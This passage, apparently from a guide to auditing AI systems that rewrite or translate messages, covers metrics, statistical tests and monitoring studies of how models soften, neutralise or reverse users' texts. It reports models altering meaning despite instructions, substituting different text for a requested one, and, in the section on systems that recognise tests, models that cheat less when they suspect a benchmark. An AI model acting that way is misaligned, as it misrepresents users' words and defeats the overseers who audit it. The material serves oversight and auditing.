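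GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024 and is now several generations old. Nobody seems to have repeated this test on a current model, so the figures show that such softening can happen without a request, but not how much today's systems do it. Newer studies of rewriting have used different kinds of text and different metrics.

### Toxicity in two languages

Finding expert raters for every language would be expensive, so translation researchers often use a toxicity classifier. The difficulty is that a classifier may give harmless sentences higher scores in one language than in another. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual MT*, a paper from Meta about translation between 1,600 languages, correct for this in two steps:

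*Corrected score* = raw score − average raw score of harmless sentences in that language

*Change* = corrected score of translation − corrected score of original

The raw score is a logit, which is above zero when the classifier considers a text more likely toxic than not, and below zero otherwise. Here is an invented example for a complaint translated from Portuguese into English:

| | Portuguese original | English translation |
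| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw score | −1 | −3 |
| Average for harmless sentences | −3 | −5 |
| Corrected score | 2 | 2 |

The raw score falls by 2 but the corrected score doesn't change, so the whole drop comes from how the classifier treats the two languages rather than from softening.

The Meta team flags a translation for added toxicity if the change in toxicity is larger than in about 95% of harmless translations and the classifier gives the translation more than a 20% chance of being toxic. In a test covering 207 languages, the team flagged no more than 1.1% of the translations from any of four systems. The test could not measure softening, because its sentences were harmless to begin with. The team also measured only added toxicity, since in their experience users mind it more than deleted toxicity. To look for softening, an auditor would have to start with offensive messages and flag unusually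 large falls in toxicity.

Subtracting an average helps if a classifier overrates the toxicity of everything in a language, but not if it detects few of that language's insults. In the second case, translations into the language would all look cleaner than their originals. Alastruey and colleagues checked their classifier in 30 languages by measuring how often it scored a toxic sentence as more toxic than a harmless one, where guessing would give 50%. The average was 86%, but individual languages ranged from 66% to 97%, and its performance in other languages is unknown.

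Matched pairs solve part of this problem, because the language averages cancel out of *D* when both letters go from Portuguese to English. The auditor then needs the correction only to report how much each letter changed or to compare languages. A classifier that misses insults would still make *D* too small.

Toxicity scores also can't detect much of the softening that matters in complaints. Changing "Mr Doyle has done nothing" to "I am still waiting for Mr Doyle" softens the complaint without removing any toxic language, because the original contains none.

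### Sentiment and emotional words

Sentiment tools rate texts from negative to positive, so they can detect changes in polite messages too. ScienceBlog's *AI Writing Tools Quietly Neutralize Human Emotions* describes a 2025 *PNAS Nexus* study in which Yifei Wang, Ashkan Eshghi, Yi Ding and Ram Gopal used these tools to compare 50,000 tweets about climate change with versions rephrased by AI models. Strongly positive and strongly negative tweets both moved towards neutral. The same happened with Amazon product reviews.

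The team tried several prompts, including explicit instructions to preserve the sentiment, and several models, including more advanced ones. They found the dampening every time, so it doesn't seem to be a quirk of one prompt or model. But these checks don't test the sentiment tools. A tool that mistakes polished writing for calm writing would do so whichever model or prompt produced the text.

The study also proposes two remedies. One is to train models to preserve emotion better, and the other is to use a predictive model to estimate the original sentiment from the AI version. The second method could help a researcher who has only the delivered texts, but because it produces an estimate, it would be weak evidence that a particular letter had been softened.

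Xu, Zhu and colleagues, in *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, found a similar tendency when Gemma, Llama 3, Llama 3.3 and Claude replied to or continued climate discussions from Twitter and Reddit. The models stayed on topic but weakened negative emotions, sometimes turning them positive. Because the models were writing new text, the study doesn't measure alteration, but it suggests that they tend toward a calmer tone in general.

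Other research seems to show the opposite. In *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, March 2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 300 personal stories. When asked to improve a story while preserving its meaning, the models increased the share of emotional words by 14% on average. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku on student essays. The models' general revisions raised the use of positive words by 37% to 54% and of negative words by 24% to 38%.

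These findings can be compatible, because a text can contain more emotional words and still have a more neutral balance. Suppose a 20-word complaint has two negative words and no positive ones, and the AI turns it into 30 words with three of each:

| | Original | Rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of emotional words | 2/20 = 10% | 6/30 = 20% |
| Balance (positive − negative, per word) | −2/20 = −0.10 | 0/30 = 0 |

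The complaint has become twice as emotional by the first measure and neutral by the second. The studies also used different texts, instructions and models, so the choice of measure may not fully explain the difference. An auditor who reports only one of the two numbers could mislead people, whichever number it is.

Word counts can misjudge tone because a simple word list counts "happy" as positive even in "I am not happy". To check whether the results were stable, van Nuenen repeated some of the rewrites, changed the randomness setting and moved the instruction to a different place in the prompt. The pattern of changes stayed much the same. This makes a fluke unlikely, but it doesn't show that readers would find the stories more emotional.

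The same study found changes that ordinary sentiment scores would miss. The models used fewer contractions, fewer causal words such as "because", and more phrases that look back on events from a distance. Losing a "because" could matter in a complaint. If "I am withholding rent because the heating is off" becomes "The heating is off. I am withholding rent", the owner has to infer the justification.

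Asking the models to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone reduced the average size of the changes by 32% overall and by about 55% for emotional words. A sender who asks for this can therefore expect the models to alter her message less, but still to alter it.

Readers in the experiments by Röttger and colleagues thought that writers who used AI were less angry and more positive, but had more extreme opinions. A single score for "strength" would mix up the softer tone and the stronger opinions, which are changes in opposite directions.

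### A position score from 0 to 1

Sentiment doesn't show which side a text is on, since a furious post can demand action on climate change and a cheerful one can make fun of it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a score for position. Price described this Oxford and Hasso Plattner study as covering four models, but the current version covers nine, all openly available except GPT-5.6 Luna. It also contains the Grok audit mentioned earlier and a mathematical model of how opinions spread through a network.

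The researchers gave the models human-written texts on 13 contested topics. In one task, the models turned single-sentence arguments into social media posts. In the other, they improved existing Twitter posts. The researchers told the models to be clear and concise "while keeping the user's voice and meaning". They worded each request three ways and collected five answers to each wording, for 15 rewrites per text. They excluded refusals. Every model refused under 2% of the time except gpt-oss-20b, which refused 8.9% of the Twitter posts.

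The score works as follows:

1. The program runs an embedding model on human-written texts about a topic. It averages the embeddings of texts labeled "in favor", and does the same for texts labeled "against".
2. For a new text, the program calculates the cosine similarity to each average and converts the two similarities into a number between 0 and 1.
3. Four more embedding models do the same. The final score is an average of the five numbers, with more weight for the models that labeled a separate set of texts more accurately.

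The conversion in step 2 uses this formula, where *s* is a similarity and *T* is a setting that controls how sharply the score reacts:

*Score* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*_for − *s*_against)/*T*))

For example, a post with a similarity of 0.62 to the "for" average and 0.58 to the "against" average scores about 0.69 when *T* is 0.05. A post equally similar to both averages scores 0.5.

Embeddings can overlook a word like "not", so the researchers reduced the problem by instructing the embedding models to focus on whether a text supports or opposes the topic. The combined classifiers correctly classified 87% of the Twitter posts and 90% of the argument sentences. These figures may be slightly too high, because most of the same texts also went into the averages. A stricter test used averages from one collection to classify texts about abortion from the other. Its accuracy was 84% in one direction and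 83% in the other.

People don't always agree on positions either. In *A Bayesian latent class analysis approach*, five people labeled 801 Canadian tweets as supporting public health measures, opposing them or neutral. Their agreement was 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model found an estimated 63% of the opposing tweets, more than most of the people did. Because people disagree, a position score can't match every reader's judgment, and the auditor shouldn't put much weight on a small shift in one message.

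### Which way the models pushed

If *x* is the score of the original and *y* is the score of the rewritten text, the bias is:

*Bias* = *y* − *x*

In one example, a sarcastic feminist post about being "ugly" for wanting a better world scored 0.704. Llama 3.1 8B replaced the sarcasm with a proud declaration that scored 0.965, a bias of +0.261. Both posts take a feminist position, but the new one is much more earnest.

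An average bias is easiest to interpret when the test contains equal numbers of supporting and opposing posts, as this one did. The following invented scores show why:

| What the model does | Supporting post | Opposing post | Average bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderates both | 0.8 → 0.7 | 0.2 → 0.3 | 0 |
| Sharpens both | 0.8 → 0.9 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 0 |
| Pushes both in favor | 0.8 → 0.9 | 0.2 → 0.3 | +0.1 |

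If an auditor tests only posts that support a position, sharpening them looks the same as pushing them in favor of it. Adding opposing posts separates the two, because sharpening moves the two sides in opposite directions and cancels out in the average, while a push in one direction changes it. The auditor should therefore also report each side separately to detect sharpening.

Tsirtsis and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B had a significant bias on all six topics in the Twitter collection. It moved posts in favor of abortion, feminism, acknowledging climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and against atheism. The other models showed broadly similar patterns, though a few of their biases weren't statistically significant.

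The main analysis left out rewrites that reversed a text's position, on the grounds that a user would be unlikely to post one. That is reasonable for a writing assistant, but users can't reject a translation or a message rewritten in transit. The paper reports these reversals separately. The table shows how often, according to the classifiers, two of the models produced them. The last two topics come from the drafting task.

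| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against → for | Gemma 3 12B: for → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for → against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Hillary Clinton | 11.7% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
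| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |

GPT-5.6 Luna reversed far fewer posts on most topics, but it still turned about a fifth of the arguments against gun control into arguments for it. On atheism, its reversals leaned slightly in the opposite direction from Gemma's. An auditor can't assume that a newer model has the same bias as an older one, or that it has none.

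Some of these reversals are probably classifier mistakes. The classifiers put about 18% of the human-written feminism posts on the wrong side, so a person should read a reversed post before treating it as proof. Other reversals are obvious. One original post mocked alarm about melting ice and ended with the hashtag "#climatechangehoax". Ministral 3 8B turned it into a warning about Arctic ice that ended with "#ClimateAction", and the score rose from 0.207 to 0.974.

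### Opinion or writing style?

The models' stated opinions only partly predict their bias. The researchers had each model write a statement about each topic and scored it the same way. The correlation between stated opinions and bias was 0.41, so stated opinions account for only about a sixth of the variation in bias (0.41² ≈ 0.17). For example, the models tended to express positive opinions about atheism but moved people's posts against it. A company that checked its model only by asking for its opinions could therefore miss or misjudge how the model changes users' messages.

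The most serious objection to the position score is that the classifiers may mistake a fluent, upbeat style for support. Gemma's bias in favor of both Clinton and Trump is consistent with this. The atheism exception doesn't rule it out, because an upbeat style could raise the score on feminism and still lower it on atheism. Many of the posts against atheism were religious, and polishing tends to make such posts inspirational. One post about Christ's sacrifice became "a powerful reminder of sacrifice and redemption", and its score moved further against atheism.

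To check that they were measuring opinions, the researchers added political views to Gemma's instructions, in seven steps from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. As expected, more liberal instructions increased the bias in favor of Clinton and reduced the bias in favor of Trump, while more conservative instructions weakened and eventually reversed the bias in favor of abortion.

The score therefore does change with opinion. But if polished writing raised every score by, say, 0.05, the check wouldn't reveal it, because the increase would be the same at all seven steps. The researchers suggest involving human participants in future work, partly because the classifiers may be inaccurate. Readers could judge the originals and rewrites without knowing which was which, as in Röttger's experiments.

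An auditor can also reduce the problem by writing the same post about two politicians and comparing the biases. This works less well for topics like feminism and atheism, because polishing may produce cheerful slogans on one and prayers on the other.

One of the three requests also included an instruction to make the post "more engaging", which could encourage stronger language. The statistical analysis allowed for differences between the wordings, but the average still includes all three.

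### Neutral essays and grammar edits

AI help can also leave a text with no clear position. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini and told the other 45 not to use AI. Twenty-eight of the 55 generated less than 40% of their text with the model, and the researchers classed the rest as heavy users.

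GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the group without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the essays without AI had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been.

The weakness is that people chose how heavily to use the model. Someone with no firm view on money and happiness may be more likely both to let an AI write the essay and to approve a neutral one. Random assignment doesn't remove this problem, because the comparison covers only the heavy users, not everyone with access. The heavy users did say their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, which suggests the model contributed more than typing. They were about as satisfied with their essays as everyone else.

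A second experiment in the paper avoids the problem by starting from finished drafts. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays about self-driving cars, received feedback from an expert and revised their own work. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and feedback to three AI models with various instructions, including one to correct only the grammar, so they could compare the AI revisions with the students' own.

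The students' revisions were small and moved the essays in different directions. The models made larger changes that mostly moved the essays in the same direction, and they shifted the essays noticeably even when instructed to fix only the grammar. The same pattern appeared with different embedding models and prompts.

The team measured these shifts with embeddings, which can change with style as well as meaning, so the distances alone don't show that a model changed anyone's argument. The feedback also complicates the results because it included advice on claims and evidence, which a model might have followed despite being told to correct only grammar. But when the team ran the models without the feedback, emotional language changed even more, so the feedback can't explain all of the changes.

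The actual edits are more convincing. One student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America wasn't ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is close to the opposite. It kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready but dropped the "perhaps". It also added that the country should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently and enjoy their advantages, which turned the student's doubt about whether the cars were worth having into advice on how to introduce them.

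## Deciding whether a difference is real and whether it lasts

A model that reverses a student's argument once may have made a mistake. To show that a system treats some messages worse than others, and keeps doing so, an auditor has to rule out chance and measurement error, and allow for changes to the system.

### A worked example

The following audit is invented. The auditor sends 200 matched pairs of letters through the building's app. The target letters criticize Mr Doyle and the controls criticize the fictitious Mr Nolan. A judge model marks every delivered letter as altered or unaltered, with these results:

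| | Control altered | Control unaltered | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target altered | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| Target unaltered | 8 | 164 | 172 |
| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

The app altered 28 of the 200 target letters (14%) and 12 of the 200 control letters (6%), so the difference *D* is 8 percentage points. Another 200 pairs would give a slightly different number. The auditor therefore calculates a 95% interval, using a method that would capture the true difference in about 95 out of 100 such audits. For matched pairs, an approximate formula is:

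*Interval* = *D* ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

Here *b* is the number of pairs with only the target altered (24), *c* is the number with only the control altered (8), and *n* is the number of pairs (200). The square root is about 5.54, which gives a margin of 5.4 points and an interval from about 2.6 to 13.4 points, so the app's bias could be quite small or very large.

She can also calculate how often a fair app would produce a result this lopsided. The exact paired test uses only the 32 pairs in which the app altered one letter and not the other, because the remaining pairs don't show which name it treats worse. If the name made no difference, each of the 32 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of 24 or more heads in 32 tosses is 0.0035, and the chance of 24 or more tails is the same, so a fair app would give a split at least this uneven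 in about 7 audits out of 1,000 (a p-value of about 0.007). This isn't the probability that the app is fair, which also depends on how plausible the suspicion was before the audit.

A small audit can easily miss a real difference. Suppose she had sent only 50 pairs, and the app had altered only the target in three and only the control in two. The difference would be 2 percentage points, with an interval from about −7 to 11. She couldn't conclude that the app is fair, because a true difference of 8 points would also fit the result.

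### Testing many topics at once

The p-value of 0.007 is convincing if her suspicion about Mr Doyle was the only one she set out to test. It is less convincing if she tested 20 topics, such as rent, noise, mold and various members of staff, with 200 pairs for each, and then reported the most striking result. Researchers commonly treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a difference. A fair app has up to a 5% chance of producing a p-value that low on each topic, so the chance of at least one false finding among 20 independent topics is as high as 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

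The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which makes it 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The result for Mr Doyle, with a p-value of 0.007, narrowly fails. A split of 25 to 7 instead of 24 to 8 would have given a p-value of 0.0021 and passed.

With a result this close, the best next step is to write 200 new pairs about Mr Doyle and test only those. The new audit has a single question, so the usual threshold of 0.05 applies again. She should expect a smaller difference the second time even if the app hasn't changed, because chance usually inflates the largest of 20 results.

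She could also plan for the correction. If the true rates matched this example, about 200 pairs would give her roughly an 80% chance of getting below 0.05. For the same chance of getting below 0.0025, she would need about 370 pairs per topic, or 7,400 in all.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

So far, the calculations have assumed that the judge model is always right. Since judges miss some changes and object to some harmless rewording, the auditor needs to know how often each happens. Sensitivity is the share of altered letters that the judge flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of unaltered letters that it flags. The rate she observes combines them:

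*Observed rate* = sensitivity × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

*True rate* = (observed rate − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The true rate for target letters is then (0.14 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 12%. For control letters it is (0.06 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or about 1.3%. The difference grows from 8 points to nearly 11, because mistakes that are equally common in both groups make a real difference look smaller.

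If the judge makes more mistakes in one group, two groups with nearly the same alteration rate can appear to differ. Suppose the app rewords complaints about Mr Doyle more heavily without changing their meaning, and the judge often mistakes this for alteration. If its false alarm rate is 13% on target letters and still 5% on controls, the true rate for target letters is (0.14 − 0.13)/(0.80 − 0.13), or about 1.5%. The control rate is still 1.3%, so almost no difference remains.

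The table shows roughly how the same 28 flagged target letters could arise in either case.

| | Target letters, 5% false alarms | Target letters, 13% false alarms | Control letters, 5% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truly altered | 24 | 3 | 3 |
| Altered and flagged | 19 | 2 | 2 |
| Unaltered but flagged | 9 | 26 | 10 |
| Total flagged | 28 | 28 | 12 |

The auditor can quickly find out which case applies by having people read the 40 flagged letters with the manager's name hidden. They would confirm about 19 of the 28 target letters in one case and only about 2 in the other. This check doesn't measure how many altered letters the judge missed, so the auditor still needs to test the judge on letters with known answers.

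She needs many unaltered letters to test the judge. With 200 of each kind, a measured false alarm rate of 5% could mean a true rate of about 2% to 8%, and a measured rate of 13% could mean about 8% to 18%. With 50 of each kind, the two ranges would overlap considerably. Even with 200, the corrected rate for target letters could be anywhere from 8% to 15%, before allowing for chance variation in the audit itself. If the false alarm rate were at the upper end of its range, the corrected rate for control letters would be below zero, which would suggest that the false alarm estimate was too high.

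### Random outputs and repeated runs

In the worked example, each letter went through the app once. Because a model's output varies from run to run, a single run can mislead. Suppose the app softens a complaint 60% of the time, whoever it is about. If the auditor sends each version of the complaint once, there is a 24% chance (0.6 × 0.4) that the app will soften only the version about Mr Doyle, and that result alone would look like proof of favoritism.

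Over 200 pairs, such accidents mostly cancel out, and the paired test allows for them. Sending each letter more than once still helps her find out what kind of problem the app has. If it alters the same 28 target letters every time, she can look for whatever in those letters is probably responsible. If it instead has a 14% chance of altering any target letter, there is no trigger word to find, and she could spend weeks looking for one.

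But ten runs of one letter are not worth as much as ten letters. Suppose that the app always treats the same letter in the same way. Ten runs would turn the 24 and 8 into 240 and 80, and the paired test would give a p-value far below one in a trillion, although nine of the ten runs were only copies. Results that depend on each other like this are clustered, and a standard formula estimates how much they are worth:

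*Effective number of pairs* = (pairs × runs) / (1 + (runs − 1) × *ρ*)

The correlation *ρ* measures how alike the results from the same pair are. It is 1 if they are always identical and 0 if they are no more alike than results from different pairs. With 200 pairs, ten runs of each and a correlation of 0.6, the 2,000 results give as much information as about 313 independent pairs run once each. More runs per pair cannot raise this above 333 (200/0.6). Sending 2,000 different pairs once each would take the same number of queries and give her far more information, if she could write that many.

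The simplest safe method is to calculate how often the app altered each letter, subtract the control's rate from the target's, and analyze the 200 differences, one for each pair. Letters that share a story can be clustered too. If all 200 pairs come from 20 basic stories and most of the alterations occur in the one about a broken lift, the result may depend more on that story than on Mr Doyle. In that case she should average the results within each story and compare the 20 averages.

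### Fixing the analysis in advance

An auditor makes many small decisions, such as whether a refusal counts as an alteration and what to do when the app crashes. If she makes them after seeing the results, she may unintentionally favor choices that support her suspicion. Deciding when to stop is especially risky. If she checks the p-value after each quarter of the letters and stops once it drops below 0.05, her chance of a false finding rises from 5% to about 13%.

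She can avoid this by publishing a dated plan before she sends anything. For the worked example, it could be as short as this:

> We suspect that the app alters complaints about Mr Doyle more often than identical complaints about Mr Nolan. We will send each of 200 pairs once, in random order, between 2 and 13 March. A refusal counts as an alteration. We will replace a pair only if the app is offline when we send one of its letters. We will correct for the judge's errors, use the exact paired test with a threshold of 0.05, and publish the result whatever it is.

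She can still look for other patterns afterwards. If the app seems to soften letters that mention children, she can report this as a lead and test it on new letters.

### AI Watchman: the same test every two weeks

Most audits happen once. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* describes AI Watchman, a system that Yunlang Dai, Emma Lurie, Danaé Metaxa and Sorelle Friedler built to repeat the same audit automatically and show the results on a public website. They took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They found about ten Wikipedia pages for each topic, for a total of 3,121 different pages, since some served several topics. They used a fixed version of each page so that later edits couldn't affect the results.

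Every two weeks, AI Watchman prompts GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat each page. DeepSeek gets the pages in English and Chinese. AI Watchman counts a reply as a refusal if it contains an error code or a phrase such as "I can't repeat". Once a week, it sends the pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a filter that labels text with categories such as violence and hate.

The table shows refusal rates from the summer of 2025. It also shows how many pages had inconsistent results, meaning the system refused or flagged them in some rounds but not others.

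| System | Refused or flagged | Inconsistent between rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 5.55% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 1.99% |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 2.95% |
| DeepSeek, English | 2.5% | 0.22% |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2.7% | 0.10% |

GPT-4.1 was inconsistent on more pages than it refused on average, so a single new refusal from it is weak evidence of a new policy. DeepSeek was much more predictable. It refused about 31% of pages on the sensitive Chinese topics in either language, while GPT-5 refused 0.4%.

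The reasons given in the replies weren't reliable either. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the page. The team retried these pages with only the first 19,000 characters and counted the refusals that remained. GPT-4.1 declined one long page, "Persecution of Uyghurs in China", yet it had repeated a longer page in more than 380 cases in the data.

#### Changes that nobody announced

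Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. Its refusal rates for related topics stayed fairly stable, and neither GPT-5 nor the moderation endpoint became stricter about Israel. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may have been responding to outside pressure over the war in Gaza.

The evidence for a policy change is weak. With about ten pages per topic, refusals would have risen from two pages to six. Even if no page moved in the other direction, an exact paired test on four changed pages gives a p-value of 0.125. The team was also watching hundreds of topics, so a few were likely to jump by chance.

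The evidence for a change on abortion is stronger because the researchers ran a follow-up test. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two abortion pages it had previously repeated, which raised its rate on the topic from 0% to 20%. About a week later, GPT-4.1's rate reached 30%. The researchers then sent GPT-4.1 four pages, including an unrelated one as a control, 100 times each.

| Page | Earlier result | Open refusals in 100 runs |
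| --- | --- | --- |
| History of abortion | Regularly refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker (control) | Not refused | 0 |

In the other 12 runs of "Abortion", GPT-4.1 neither repeated the page nor openly refused. A single run can mislead, since "Anti-abortion movements" had a 75% refusal rate and one run in four would therefore show no refusal.

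Nobody had run these pages 100 times in August, so the follow-up can't directly show that the rates went up. But if GPT-4.1 had already been openly refusing "Abortion" 88% of the time, the chance of it not doing so would have been 12% in any one earlier round and about 1% in two. The researchers' conclusion that refusals probably increased is therefore reasonable.

On September 3, Texas lawmakers passed a bill restricting abortion pills, and the researchers wonder whether it prompted the change. OpenAI announced nothing, and the researchers acknowledge that they can only speculate about the cause.

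#### The cost of repeats

One round cost about $10 for DeepSeek in both languages, $55 for GPT-4.1 and between $150 and $210 for GPT-5. Running all three weekly for a year would cost between $11,180 and $14,300, and the researchers warn that repeating the queries to measure random variation could multiply this by a hundred.

Repeating only a few pages is much cheaper. At the same prices, 100 runs of an average page through GPT-4.1 would cost less than $2. An auditor can run everything once, then repeat the pages that changed and a random sample of those that didn't. Repeating only the changed pages would have missed "Anti-abortion movements". It also helps to run a few sensitive pages 100 times at the start as a baseline for later comparisons.

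#### Refusals that don't look like refusals

AI Watchman's refusal rates leave out the behavior closest to silent alteration. GPT-5 sometimes offered a "neutral" summary or a version without the graphic parts instead of repeating a page. At other times it agreed to repeat the full text, then stopped partway through and asked whether to continue.

In February 2025, DeepSeek refused to repeat a text about Taiwan in English, Chinese, Spanish and French, though not in Russian. By April it was replacing the text with one that called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". Anyone counting refusals would have recorded this as an improvement, although DeepSeek had gone from visibly refusing to substituting a different text.

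GPT-5's low refusal rate should also be interpreted with caution, because OpenAI has been replacing outright refusals with partial answers. The phrases that signal a refusal also changed so much between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 that the team had to write an almost entirely new list. If the new list catches a smaller share of refusals than the old one, the measured rate will fall even if both models refuse equally often. The same problem arises when a judge has different error rates for target and control letters, except that here the two groups are two dates.

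The researchers later built classifiers to find evasive replies, but they still had to check hundreds by hand and decided against adding the classifiers to the regular monitoring. Measuring how much of the original page came back would catch cuts and replacements without a list of phrases.

### When the system changes during an audit

A round of AI Watchman takes about ten days, and a company can update its model during that time. The model behind the building's app could also be updated during an audit. If the auditor sends all the letters about Mr Doyle one week and all the letters about Mr Nolan the next, an update over the weekend between could look like favoritism. She should send both letters in a pair close together and choose at random which goes first.

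An update halfway through the audit can still make the average misleading. If the app treats the two names 16 points differently before the update and identically afterwards, the average difference will be 8 points, which wasn't the true difference on any day. Plotting the difference by date would show the drop, and a record of the app's version number might too.

Suppose the owner hears about the audit and announces that he has fixed the app. The auditor sends another 200 pairs in June, and the app alters only the target in 18 and only the control in 14. The difference has fallen from 8 points to 2, and its p-value is now about 0.6. Luck could explain the 6-point improvement, since its interval runs from about −2 to 14, so the auditor can't yet conclude that the repair worked. She needs more pairs to find out. She could also reuse the March letters and compare how the app treated each one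 on the two dates, which often gives a narrower interval.

Some changes come and go between tests. A filter that a company switches on for the week of an election could be gone before the next fortnightly audit. Sending a few of the most sensitive letters every day would catch a large change of this kind. The auditor should use several accounts, because companies often try out a new version on some of their users before giving it to everyone.

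### Systems that recognize tests

An audit can also fail because the system treats test messages differently from real ones. Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

Telling a model that it is being tested can affect what it does. A forum post by peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes a quick experiment in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had an opportunity to cheat on a task. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions included a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The post describes these findings as very tentative.

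No comparable experiment seems to exist for a translator or summarizer. These systems usually see one short message at a time, which gives them fewer clues that they are being tested than a long task does. Still, if the building's app recognized half of the auditor's pairs as tests and delivered those letters faithfully, a true difference of 8 points would shrink to 4. With a typical result of 12 pairs where only the target was altered and 4 where only the control was, the p-value would be about 0.08, and she would probably report that she had found nothing.

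Messages that resemble ordinary traffic reduce this risk because they contain fewer signs of a test. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a news summary, similarly warns software developers that inconsistent data can reveal a test to a model. The auditor's letters should have greetings and the occasional typing error, and her accounts should also send messages about routine matters such as parcels and bicycle storage, though donated messages are better still.

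Good experimental design can look suspicious, because few tenants send the same complaint twice with a different name in it, send it 100 times, or mention error code E-47 in every letter. The auditor can send the two letters in a pair from different accounts, choosing at random which account sends which, and spread any repeats over several weeks.

She can also check how recognizable her test letters are by mixing them with real ones, with the senders' permission, and asking a capable model to pick out the tests. If that model does no better than chance, the app's model is unlikely to do much better. In a separate check, she can add an obvious label such as "TEST 14" to a random half of her letters. If the app alters the labeled letters less often, it is reacting to signs of testing, and it may also be altering the unlabeled ones less often than it alters real letters.

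## Tracing a change to the model, the instructions or a filter

An auditor who has shown that the building's app keeps dropping accusations against Mr Doyle still doesn't know why. The model may have learned to do this in training, the app's maker may have instructed it to protect staff, or a separate filter may delete sentences that contain his name. The maker could switch off a filter in an afternoon, but might have to retrain or replace the model to change what it learned in training.

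### Where an alteration can arise

A developer usually trains a language model in two stages. The model first learns from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. It is then trained on example answers and ratings to follow requests and to decline some of them. The operator, the company that builds a product on the model, then adds instructions that the model receives with every message and users normally don't see. Filters may check the text going into the model or coming out of it. Ordinary software handles the other tasks, such as searching the web or displaying the result.

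| Layer | How it could remove or soften a complaint | Test that helps isolate it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training text | The model has mostly seen polite letters in the recipient's language | Compare languages or scripts, with harmless messages as controls |
| Later training | The developer rewarded calm, conciliatory answers | Run the model on another computer, without the operator's instructions or filters |
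| Standing instructions | One line asks for respect towards staff | Remove one instruction at a time |
| Filter | A keyword list contains "Doyle" | Look for early stops, cut-off text and error codes, and see whether repeats agree |
| Surrounding software | The app displays only the start of a message | Compare the text that reached the phone with the text on the screen |

With full access, the auditor could send the same matched pairs through several versions of the app. Here are some invented results:

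| Version | Accusation dropped: Mr Doyle | Accusation dropped: Mr Nolan | *D* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finished app | 46% | 12% | 34 points |
| Output filter off | 45% | 12% | 33 points |
| Filter off, staff instruction removed | 14% | 11% | 3 points |
| Model alone | 13% | 11% | 2 points |

Taking out the staff instruction removes almost all of the difference between the two names. The model alone still drops more than a tenth of the accusations, but for both names.

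Removing layers one at a time can mislead her if two of them make the same change. Suppose the instruction and the filter would each remove the accusation. If she switched off only one, the accusation would still be missing, and she might wrongly conclude that neither was responsible. She should therefore also start from the model alone and add each layer separately.

Companies seldom give outsiders this much access, so researchers have mostly studied whichever layer they could reach.

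### Removing one instruction at a time

X published the instructions for "Explain this post", the Grok feature mentioned earlier, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could rebuild the feature and change its instructions. They took the abortion posts in their Twitter collection that were still online and kept at most one per account, which left 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts.

The team ran each of the 78 posts through Grok five times, and Grok wrote three one-sentence claims per run, for 1,170 claims in all. A judge model, GPT-5.4, labeled each claim as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral. On pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post's side and 10% opposed it. On pro-life posts, more than half supported the post's side and 4% opposed it.

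The researchers calculated two measures, which are both zero if Grok treats the two sides alike:

*Support bias* = share of pro-life claims on pro-life posts − share of pro-choice claims on pro-choice posts

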